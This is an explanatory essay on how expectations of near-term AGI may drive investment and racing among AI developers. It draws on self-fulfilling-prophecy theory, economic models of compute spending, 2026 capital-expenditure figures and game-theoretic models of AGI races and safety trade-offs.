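# How belief in near-term AGI can speed up the AI race and bring AGI sooner

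## The feedback loop and what it claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it, and the heads of some of them expect to succeed within a few years. That expectation may affect when AGI arrives. A company that thinks AGI is three years away has more reason to spend heavily and move fast than one that thinks it is thirty years away. Its rivals then have reason to keep up, and their combined effort may bring AGI sooner. If it does, the early forecast will look correct in hindsight, and researchers will have had less time to learn how to make such a system safe. People disagree about how strong this feedback loop is, and at least part of what they attribute to it has a simpler explanation, which is that technical progress drives both the forecasts and the arrival of AGI.

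### Terms

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend on how it is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a system must equal the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers discussed in the RAND review, the median estimate for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median estimate for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116.

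An AI timeline is a forecast, usually a probability distribution, of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance that an "automated coder" would exist by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The update also states that the group's forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a reader who takes them as unconditional predictions will expect AGI too early if anyone slows down.

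A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It is racing when it speeds up, spends more or cuts precautions to beat a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a stricter definition, in which an actor is racing only if its decisions about frontier AI are driven mainly by the wish to reach AGI before others. A company that rushes out a product to win customers would not count.

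Safety time is the time left for safety work before AI reaches a dangerous level of capability. That point may come before AGI. Sarma and colleagues note that systems well short of general intelligence could pose significant risks in cybersecurity or biological research.

### The four links

The loop begins when people expect AGI soon and therefore spend more and move faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote company heads who predict early dates. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that AI agents smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could exist "as early as 2026", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put human-level AI "probably three to five years away". A company can plan a budget around dates like these. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat the belief that AGI is feasible soon as a premise of the usual case for racing, because many people would care less about who builds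 AGI if it were far off.

Rivals see the spending and respond. They don't have to share the belief behind it, as long as they fear what would happen if they ignored it and it turned out to be right. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, describes a commercial form of this pressure, in which one company announces a breakthrough and others rush out their own releases, often cutting short planned safety evaluations.

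The combined effort then brings AGI sooner. The clearest version of this link is the economic model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Each firm in the model divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but slows arrival. Giving every firm more resources always brings the expected arrival forward. So does splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms, because each firm shifts its share towards speed. These results follow from the assumption that resources increase speed, and the model can't be used to determine how many months sooner a given sum would bring AGI in practice.

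Finally, milestones that arrive ahead of schedule confirm the early date and persuade forecasters to shorten their timelines, so the loop starts again from an earlier expected date. The shorter wait also leaves less time for safety work. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect a race to reduce the time available for work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its designers intend, and to draw money and people away from safety research during the time that remains.

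A weak link anywhere weakens the whole loop. If a forecast of early AGI doubled spending but a chip shortage kept the extra money from buying any progress, AGI would arrive no sooner. Loop gain, written *k*, measures the combined strength of the links. It is the number of years by which the actual arrival moves when developers' expected arrival moves by one year. If developers come to expect AGI a year earlier, it arrives about five weeks earlier with a *k* of 0.1 and six months earlier with a *k* of 0.5.

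### The bank run, and where it stops being a guide

The idea that a belief can make itself true has a well-known source in sociology, Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). Merton used the example of an invented bank, the Last National, which is sound one morning in 1932. A rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors. Some of them queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms others, and within two days the bank is insolvent. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation that prompts new behaviour, which then makes the account true. Afterwards, the person who spread the rumour can cite the bank's failure as proof of having been right all along. Merton called this persistence of mistaken belief a "reign of error". He thought self-fulfilling prophecies were peculiar to human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect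 its orbit.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, made the structure more exact. In a bank run, each withdrawal gives the next depositor a better reason to think the bank is failing, which leads to more withdrawals. Biggs also dropped Merton's requirement that the belief be false at the start, which is often impossible to check, and asked instead whether the outcome would have been different if people had believed something else. That version suits AGI better than Merton's. Nobody can establish whether "AGI by 2030" was false when a developer first believed it, but we can ask what would have happened if the same developer had expected AGI by 2050.

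Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved mistake the causal order and think their belief merely followed the facts. AGI is a mixed case, as is Moore's Law, its closest precedent in the computer industry. Moore's Law began as an observation about the pace of improvement in computer chips and became a schedule that chipmakers worked to. Gordon Moore himself, quoted by Sarma and colleagues, called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" and explained that every firm knew it would fall behind if it did not keep to the schedule. People who understand this are closer to drivers who keep left because everyone else does, which Biggs classes as a convention. The same is true of a developer who says openly that it must hurry because others are hurrying.

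The bank analogy fails at a more basic point. Enough frightened depositors can always make a bank fail, because withdrawals themselves ruin it, but spending does not by itself produce AGI. If training ever larger models on ever more computing power could not produce general intelligence, confidence in that method would not help, and the money would be wasted unless it led to another method. Moore's Law had the same limit, since a shared schedule could coordinate the chip industry only while physics allowed the next step.

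If the method does not work, the investment bubble, another of Biggs's examples, is a better comparison. Charles Ponzi's scheme promised a 50% return in 45 days and paid earlier investors with money from later ones. Those payments made the scheme more credible and drew in more money, until it collapsed and showed that the belief sustaining it was false. An AGI boom built on a method that does not work could look just like a successful one for years.

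A further difference is that Merton's bank would have survived for many years without the rumour, whereas developers who expect AGI soon may only change the date of something that would have come anyway. Belief in near-term AGI could also delay it. In a footnote, Merton mentions the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that prevents it from coming true. A forecast of imminent AGI would be an example if it frightened governments into restricting AGI's development.

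### Three claims of different strength

People who say that belief in near-term AGI speeds up AI can mean that it brings AGI a little sooner, that it brings AGI much sooner, or that it creates a race that wouldn't otherwise exist. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

The claim that belief in near-term AGI brings AGI slightly sooner is hard to deny, because it requires only that optimistic forecasts attract some money and talent, and that these produce some progress. Sarma and colleagues make roughly this claim, writing that optimistic forecasts "may accelerate development" and that pessimistic ones may slow it. Someone who accepts this can still think the effect is too small to matter for policy.

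Critics of the industry often write as though the effect were large. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that people who warned of imminent AGI wanted to slow its development but "have only accelerated it". Without their overselling, he writes, "we might have had more time to prepare". Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues more theoretically, in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, that AGI is a promise set so far into a vague future that nobody can check it, so it keeps drawing investment and helps create a technology that does not yet exist.

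Neither author measures how much belief in near-term AGI changes when AGI arrives, and both are sceptical about the technology. Marcus thought that timelines of two to three years failed "the sniff test", and Belsunces Gonçalves doubts that AGI is feasible at all. If they are right, this belief makes AI companies richer and more powerful. Whether it also brought AGI closer depends on how much progress the money bought, and an author who thinks the method is failing has little reason to say the money bought much.

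The claim that belief creates the race concerns beliefs about rivals more than beliefs about when AGI will arrive. Merton's example is two nations that believe war is inevitable, arm against each other, and so help bring it about. *Are you really in a race?* gives two historical cases in which the United States sped up a dangerous technology to compete with a rival that was not racing. American scientists pushed for an atomic bomb because they feared a German one, but the Nazis decided against such a project in 1942. Fear of Soviet missiles drove an American build-up, although the Soviets had decided against their own in 1958.

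Rendall and colleagues suspect something similar of the United States and China. They say it is far from clear that the two countries are racing to AGI, and that China, at least in public, is not acting as though it were trying to get there first. They warn that China may feel compelled to start racing if belief in a race spreads.

The claim is much weaker for companies than for governments. Sarma and colleagues recount that between 17 November and 11 December 2025, four frontier developers each released a major model, and each briefly took top positions on capability tests before the next overtook it. Firms that sell similar products to the same customers would compete like this whatever they thought about AGI. Belief in near-term AGI was not needed to start this competition, though it may intensify it or change what the firms are willing to risk.

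Belief in near-term AGI could also start a race without bringing AGI much sooner, if all the developers were waiting for the same scarce chips. If a single rich developer became convinced that AGI was near and spent accordingly, AGI could arrive much sooner without a race.

### The rival explanation

Technical progress might explain both why forecasts shorten and why AGI arrives sooner, without the forecasts or the urgency speeding it up. When AI systems improve quickly, forecasters expect AGI sooner because it is in fact closer, and developers spend more because their products work. Biggs calls such a case an "inductively derived prophecy". For example, a teacher expects a gifted pupil to do well, and the pupil does, but would have done just as well without the teacher's expectation.

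Recent revisions to forecasts fit this pattern. Over the first months of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the best-known forecasters of early AGI, moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group made a larger revision in November, after METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. That milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish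 of the group, had previously put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at 50%.

The loop depends on the leaders of AI companies expecting AGI early, because they set the budgets. It doesn't depend on the public expecting the same. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that the public, AI experts and forecasters with excellent records elsewhere had all expected slower progress. These groups can hardly have caused the speed by believing in it. Company leaders, however, were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18.

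Technical progress is hard to treat as a separate cause because much of it depends on expensive computing power and staff, and some investors paid for these because they expected AGI. Investors persuaded by a forecast in 2023 may have helped fund a result that persuades forecasters in 2026. The rival explanation excludes the loop entirely only if developers would have spent as much and moved as fast had they expected AGI in 2060.

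Nobody can run that experiment. Psychologists can give teachers false expectations about randomly chosen pupils and compare the pupils' results at the end of the year, but AGI will arrive only once, so there will be no second case in which developers believed something else. Economic historians face a similar problem with real bank failures. According to Biggs, they check how well a bank's earlier finances and outside economic shocks predict its failure, and treat panic as a plausible cause only of the failures that these cannot explain.

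## How an expected early arrival justifies spending now

AI chips bought today will be scrap long before 2050, so a company that expects AGI within five years has a reason to buy them now that a company expecting AGI in 2050 doesn't have. This alone can raise spending, but by how much is harder to establish, because companies also buy the same chips to serve paying customers.

### Why the date matters to an investor

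*GATE* (2025), the technical paper for an economic model built by the research group Epoch AI, says AI hardware depreciates by about 30% a year, much faster than ordinary capital. Some chips fail, and the rest become uncompetitive as newer ones do the same work more cheaply. At that rate, a stock of chips loses about half its value in two years and more than three-quarters in five.

A company that waits to spend can also buy better chips. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) cites an extrapolation of past trends in which the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. If that trend continued, a company that expected AGI in ten years could wait five years and then buy four times as much computing power for the same money.

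A company that wants a large stock of working chips when AGI arrives should build it up over the few years before, rather than at the last moment. A new chip factory often takes between 1.6 and 2.2 years to go from construction to production. Rapid expansion also strains the supply chain, so the faster the industry tries to grow, the more each extra unit of compute costs. If the company moves its expected date for AGI from 2040 to 2030, heavy spending that could have waited until the mid-2030s becomes urgent in 2026.

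The same reasoning applies less to buildings and grid connections, which last for decades, or to research knowledge, which doesn't wear out at all.

An invented example shows how the probability of early arrival affects a decision. Suppose that the first company to build AGI will win a prize worth $1 trillion. A new data centre would cost $20 billion and last five years. If AGI arrives during those years, owning the data centre raises the company's chance of winning by five percentage points. If AGI arrives later, the data centre makes no difference. The value of the bet is then

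probability of AGI within five years × 0.05 × $1 trillion.

The bet is worth $5 billion at a probability of 10% and $25 billion at 50%. Building pays only above the break-even point of 40%. A company that was certain AGI would arrive in year eight would value the bet at nothing, however confident it was in the technology.

Revenue from ordinary customers lowers the chance of AGI needed to justify building. If customers would pay the company $10 billion, after running costs, to use the data centre over its life, the bet on AGI has to cover only the other $10 billion, and a 20% chance is enough. If they would pay $20 billion, the company should build whatever it thinks about AGI. Belief in an early date therefore affects only projects that ordinary revenue would not pay for and that are close enough to break-even for a change of forecast to alter the decision. In the original example, a company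 that raised its estimate from 10% to 30% would still not build.

The example also makes the bet look better than it is by assuming that five-year-old chips are as good as new ones. The five-point advantage depends on what rivals build in the meantime.

### Davidson's "wake-up"

Davidson's report, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published in June 2023, models AI progress and includes an increase in investment. The model tracks the effective compute in the largest training run, which is the product of software quality, the compute a dollar buys and the amount spent. Davidson's best guess was that 10<sup>36</sup> computing operations, with 2020 algorithms, would be enough to train an AI that could do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. An AI that could do 20% of those tasks would need 10,000 times less compute.

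In Davidson's model, investment grows at roughly its recent rate until AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. Davidson called this moment "wake-up". After it, labour and capital for hardware research grow by about 17% a year instead of 4%, and labour for software research grows by 25% instead of 20%. Spending on the largest training run roughly triples each year while developers devote a growing share of the world's AI chips to it. Later, this spending doubles about every three years, up to a cap of around 1% of world output.

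In the median simulation, AI took about three years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. The median year for AGI was 2043. Biological Anchors, an earlier framework with the same assumptions about how much compute AGI would need, gave 2053. It assumed that spending on the largest training run would grow by only 3% a year after reaching about $200 billion. Faster spending explains only part of the ten-year difference, because Davidson's model also included AI speeding up AI research and developers using enormous amounts of compute to run their systems.

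These dates are now mainly of historical interest, but the way the model represents investors still matters. Wake-up depends on what AI can do, and nobody in the model has an expected date for AGI. Davidson suggested that the extra money might come from AI companies reinvesting their revenue or from outside investors attracted by impressive demonstrations, and estimated the overall growth rates without modelling either source in detail. The model is therefore closer to the rival explanation than to the feedback loop. Belief would have an effect of its own only if investors woke up early because of a forecast.

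### Foresight in GATE

In GATE, a model Epoch AI released in March 2025, investment depends on what investors foresee. A single imaginary planner runs the world economy, continually dividing output between consumption and investment in chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. The planner tries to maximize the total benefit from consumption over time, giving less weight to later benefits.

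In the basic version the planner knows in advance how much effective compute it will take to automate any given share of tasks. Above a starting threshold, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same additional share, until AI can do everything. The stock of compute changes according to the equation

d*Q*/d*t* = *I* × *H* − 0.3 × *Q*,

where *Q* is the stock, *I* is investment after subtracting the extra costs of rapid expansion, and *H* is the compute that a dollar buys. The last term is the 30% depreciation. It penalises the planner for buying too early, while the costs of rapid expansion penalise buying too late.

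The planner nevertheless starts spending heavily at once. When Epoch AI (2025) announced *GATE*, it reported that investment in compute could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. Most of this spending comes before AI produces much of value, because the planner anticipates the gains from later automation. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) put the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion. They explained that the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, so it can be worth spending trillions to reach full automation sooner.

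Potlogea and Ho also tested how far doubt would reduce spending. They gave the planner a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks. They also lowered the planner's perceived returns on research, to imitate companies that capture only part of the benefit of their discoveries. Together these changes cut initial investment by a little over a third, from 24% of world output to about 15%. The lower returns made almost no difference by themselves, so nearly all of the fall came from doubt about full automation.

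That is a rough estimate of how much investment responds to belief, but it is a poor guide to what a company would do. The planner doubts whether AI can ever do everything, while the feedback loop depends on when people expect it to. The planner also has no rivals and collects the whole economy's gains, whereas a company competes for a share of them. Potlogea and Ho themselves considered the model's forecast of 23% economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and Epoch AI advised readers to treat the results as qualitative.

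The qualitative result is more dependable. If building takes time and the prize is large, an investor who foresees automation will spend before the revenue arrives. GATE also contains the complete feedback loop, since the planner's expected date for automation already accounts for the effect of the planner's own spending. In the basic model, the planner correctly expects early automation, which comes early partly because of the investment that this expectation justifies.

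### What the largest investors are spending

Actual spending is far below GATE's optimum but has grown very quickly. Sarma and colleagues, citing a 2025 source, put annual AI infrastructure investment by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at more than $300 billion. Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* that the same four companies spent over $210 billion on capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026 alone, 84% more than a year earlier. His growth rates imply that they spent about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and about $250 billion in all of 2024.

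The companies raised their plans for 2026 considerably in the first half of the year and changed them little afterwards. The table gives their guidance in billions of dollars, as compiled by Fitzgerald.

| Company | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140+ (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
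| Total | 640+ | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Spending totals vary with what an analyst includes. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) cites a July estimate of nearly $800 billion for 2026, which also counts finance leases and customer prepayments. Excluding capital spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, would lower the total.

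The early guidance for 2027 that Fitzgerald reported at the end of October was qualitative. If the four companies only held spending at its third-quarter rate, they would spend about $840 billion in 2027. According to *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, the four companies and Oracle had disclosed more than $3 trillion in contractual commitments for the coming years, covering leases, construction, energy and equipment. Regulatory filings showed over $1 trillion of this at Google's parent company, Alphabet, nearly eight times its figure a year earlier, and over $800 billion at Meta.

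This growth is much faster than Davidson expected even after wake-up. He guessed that worldwide spending on AI compute would then double about every three years, or roughly 26% a year. The comparison is loose because capital spending includes buildings and other equipment, and the figures cover only four companies. It still suggests that investors woke up more abruptly than he assumed in his model.

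### Why they are spending it

The companies and their observers give three main reasons for this spending: the expected arrival of AGI, revenue from current customers, and the fear of falling behind.

Sarma and colleagues attribute the investment to "expectations of transformative capabilities" and call it an implicit forecast. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, found similar expectations among employees of AI developers interviewed in January 2026. Although they did not all agree, it was well within their expectations that "powerful AI", meaning systems that can reason and act autonomously across a range of domains, would arrive within three to five years. A chip stays useful for about as long, so people with these expectations could justify buying chips now as a bet on powerful AI.

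There is also strong evidence of ordinary demand for AI. Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, reported strong growth in both companies' cloud businesses, which rent computing power to customers. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, found the same high demand and very high spending in Amazon's results. CNAS says AI companies increasingly focus on revenue from businesses, consumers and governments, or from using AI internally, for example to target advertisements better.

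Fear of falling behind could lead companies to spend just as much, even without present profit or a belief that AGI is near. Sarma and colleagues list this fear as a possible motive. Belsunces Gonçalves describes a similar pressure on investors, saying that hype pushes them to invest by creating the impression that an opportunity is about to close. Sarma and colleagues also mention the possibility that a handful of very rich companies have few other investments that look as attractive.

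Total capital spending can't distinguish these motives, because each would increase it. A cloud company's accounts can also make one motive look like another. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from the large cloud companies. If a developer signs a contract because it expects AGI in three years, the cloud company records ordinary customer revenue, and may build a data centre to serve that customer without having any view on AGI. Circular financing, which CNAS notes among the major AI companies, makes the motives even harder to distinguish. A supplier invests in a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products, so some of the apparent demand is the supplier's own investment coming back.

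The motives would be easier to separate if AI revenue stalled while developers still expected AGI soon. Companies spending to serve customers would then cut back, while those betting on AGI would continue. Through October 2026, demand, expectations of AGI and rivals' budgets were all high, so total spending was consistent with any mix of motives. Microsoft's $5 billion cut in guidance doesn't help separate them, because it happened when other companies delivered capacity late and doesn't show how much Microsoft wanted to buy.

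The scale of the spending is weaker evidence of belief in AGI than it first appears. In the GATE model, a planner convinced of full automation would have invested $25 trillion in 2025. The four companies expect to spend about 3% of that in 2026. Potlogea and Ho could not determine why actual spending is so much lower. Companies may expect to capture only a small part of the benefits, or may fear future regulation and taxes, or the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. But investors who were confident of full automation and expected to collect most of its value would probably be spending far more.

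Long commitments, such as multi-year leases and energy contracts, are also ambiguous because they could equally be bets on AGI or on businesses continuing to rent computing power for many years. Buying short-lived chips that no current customer needs would be better evidence that companies expect AGI soon, but the published totals do not show how many of those chips they are buying.

Present demand would probably support much of the spending, and belief in near-term AGI probably adds some more. Nobody has measured how much it adds. The effect may be larger for AI developers, whose leaders set budgets with AGI in mind, than for the cloud companies that build most of the data centres.

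### Spending as evidence that AGI is near

Forecasters sometimes treat spending on AI as a reason to expect AGI soon. Sarma and colleagues include this reasoning in their list of forecasting methods and contrast today's spending with earlier enthusiasm for AI. The most ambitious project of the 1980s boom in expert systems, a knowledge base called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. The large technology companies now invest hundreds of times as much every year, and their shareholders will lose heavily if the companies are wrong.

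Sarma and colleagues also note that this evidence is weakened because the companies investing the most are often the ones predicting the earliest dates. These companies use their forecasts to justify their spending, and the spending then makes the forecasts more credible. An outsider may count a company's forecast and its data centre as two pieces of evidence, though both reflect the same belief.

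An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, or odds of 1 to 4. A company then commits to a huge data centre. The forecaster thinks this commitment is twice as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't, because the company may have seen results that outsiders haven't. The odds double to 2 to 4, and the probability rises to 33%.

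If the company based its decision on the same public test results and forecasts that the forecaster had already used, its commitment adds no new information, and the probability should stay at 20%. Suppose four companies make similar commitments. A forecaster who treats these as four independent judgements doubles the odds four times, to 16 to 4, or 80%. If three of the companies were only copying the first, the probability should still be at most 33%.

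Forecasters can also count spending twice, because it both causes progress and indicates what investors believe. Models like Davidson's convert spending into compute, and compute into an earlier date for AGI. The double counting happens when a forecaster takes the date from such a model, then moves it earlier because companies would not spend so much without good reason. That adjustment is justified only to the extent that investors know something the model leaves out.

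People who invest in AI sometimes know more about its progress than outside forecasters do. In April 2026, CNAS recounts, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found a dangerous number of previously unknown security flaws and that it would not release the model to the public. Anyone who had worked with Mythos before the announcement knew more about the state of AI than outside forecasters did. When people with such access invest, their investment is some evidence of how far AI has advanced, but outsiders can rarely tell whether investors have this access or have only read the same forecasts as everyone else.

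Revenue has a milder version of the problem. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses three measures to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need: the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and revenue. The three methods gave similar arrival dates, which the forecasters took as a somewhat encouraging sign that their results were robust. Revenue is better evidence than capital spending because most customers pay for what AI can do now. But it is not fully independent evidence if some of the money comes from circular deals, or from businesses that buy AI mainly because they expect it to transform their industry soon. All three dates also depend on a projection of how fast effective compute will grow. If an investment boom leads the forecasters to raise that projection, all three dates will move earlier,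 and their agreement won't be further evidence that the forecast is right.

A forecaster can avoid most of the double counting by using spending figures only to estimate how much compute developers will have. The forecaster can't tell from the size of investors' budgets whether they have seen something that outsiders haven't.

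## Why developers hurry when they think the finish is near

A developer that competes with others must also consider what they will do. The company in the data-centre example could decide by looking at its own odds, but those odds change if its rivals speed up. Several game theorists have built models of a race to AGI. In most of these models, the players have no view about when AGI will arrive. They hurry because they fear coming second, however far away the finish is. A nearer date matters in only a few of the models, and in some cases it makes the players more cautious.

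### Racing without a date

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model on which much later work builds. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster.

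A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 after a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team therefore weighs a better chance of winning against a greater chance that its victory will be a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, *n* teams settle on a safety level of

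μ / (*e* × *n*),

or on complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity lower safety. A larger μ raises it, because cutting corners gains a team little when differences in skill mostly decide the race.

The table shows the chance of disaster under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, in a race where capability can reach twice the maximum safety level (μ = 2).

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
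| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can tell when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble because it is unlikely to win safely, and a leader that can see a close second has reason to drop some precautions. Complete ignorance is always the safest case, but the other results have exceptions. If skill matters far more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability, extra teams make the race slightly safer, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

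This model doesn't include dates, so a belief about when AGI will arrive can't affect the teams directly, though it might affect them indirectly. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, since they knew their own resources but not how hard AI was or which route would lead to it. People who expect AGI soon usually also have a view about how to build it. That view lets them judge how they compare with their rivals, and in the model, teams that can judge this take more risks.

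In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, the economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn found that firms may race even for a prize they would be better off without. As described earlier, each firm in their model shifts resources from safety to speed as more firms enter. Above a critical number of firms, the risk of disaster is so high that even a firm that achieves AGI can expect to lose, yet the firms keep racing.

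An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that safe AGI would be worth $100 billion to the winner, a disaster would cost every firm $120 billion, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The winner then has an expected loss of $10 billion. If four equally matched firms compete, each has a one-in-four chance of winning and an expected loss of $47.5 billion. But a firm that drops out while the others continue has an expected loss of $60 billion, because it faces the same risk of disaster and can't win the prize. Dziuda gave the reason to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy: "Because other firms are racing." With fewer firms, each would spend a larger share on safety. If that cut the risk to 30%, the winner would have an expected gain of $34 billion.

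The effect of money on risk also depends on the number of firms. If there are few, more resources for each can make AGI safer, because they can afford more safety work as well as more speed. Above the critical number, more resources make disaster more likely. In the model, the arrival date results from how the firms spend, and they race even without a forecast.

### Why a disaster that hits everyone may deter nobody

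The firm that drops out in the example is no safer from disaster than one that stays in. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a model around this point. In the model, two players can each deploy AGI and must decide whether to go first. The danger is preemption, which means acting earlier than one would alone for fear that a rival will act first.

Let *V* be the value of AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it and π the probability that it is aligned. If it is misaligned, both players suffer a loss of *D*. The player that deploys second, the follower, gets a share *S* of the value. The leader can then expect

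(1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*,

and the follower can expect

*S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines. Subtracting the second from the first removes it and leaves

(1 − 2*S*)π*V* − *I*.

A player gains by going first whenever this is positive, however terrible the disaster would be.

Suppose deployment costs $10 billion, AGI has a 50% chance of being aligned, a disaster would cost each player $100 billion, and the follower gets none of AGI's value. Going first is better than going second once AGI is worth more than $20 billion, but a player with no rival would deploy only if it were worth more than $120 billion. Tan calls the range between these values, where players deploy at an expected loss, the "suicide region". At a value of $60 billion, for example, the leader can expect to lose $30 billion but deploys anyway, because the follower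 can expect to lose $50 billion. A worse disaster widens this range. If it would cost each player $1 trillion, the first threshold stays at $20 billion while the second rises to $1,020 billion.

Tan's equations include time only as the time already spent on safety research, which raises π. The players don't act on a forecast of when AGI will become possible, since they can already deploy it.

Tan offers two ways to close the suicide region. The first is a penalty that falls only on the player that deploys, so that it doesn't cancel out. The disaster costs each player *D*, so the penalty must be at least 2*D* to delay deployment until the two players together can expect to gain. In the example, a penalty of $200 billion raises the threshold for going first from $20 billion to $220 billion. No court would survive an existential disaster to collect damages, so Tan proposes that the developer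 pay a deposit before deployment. Tan accepts that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. Smaller deposits would still discourage some deployments, and the full amount might be affordable for disasters that people survive.

Tan describes a deposit that the developer loses for deploying without a safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong, but in the equations the developer loses it only if the AGI is misaligned. In the example, $100 billion would be enough if the developer were certain to lose it for deploying without a certificate.

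The second remedy is to share the prize. The suicide region closes if the follower's share is at least

(1 − π)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*).

The required share is about 45% in the example and approaches 50% as the possible disaster gets worse. At 50%, a player has no reason to go first. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) had already studied an agreement to share the profits from AGI, often called a windfall clause, by building on the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Tan thinks the two remedies work best together, because a developer might willingly lose a large deposit to win everything.

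*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, gives a more hopeful answer. It models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. The country that reaches AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added risk.

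A country whose rival is keeping to the baseline pace can improve its chance of being first by accelerating, but it then brings the cost *c* on itself. Restraint is stable if

*c* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

With *A* at 100, *B* at 20 and *x* at 25%, accelerating brings an expected gain of 20, so a shared cost of 30 would deter it. If the cost were only 10, the countries would face the prisoner's dilemma of the title, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did.

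The two models agree more than their conclusions suggest. If one of RAND's countries has already accelerated, both will incur *c* whatever the other does. As in Tan's model, *c* then has no effect on which choice is better for the other country, and that country should accelerate too. The models differ on what happens when a player holds back. In RAND's model, two countries that both hold back avoid the added risk, so a country that accelerates first creates it. In Tan's model, a player that holds back lets its rival deploy, with the same chance of disaster. Tan explains the difference similarly, describing RAND's game as the choice before a race begins and the preemption game as the choice once it is under way.

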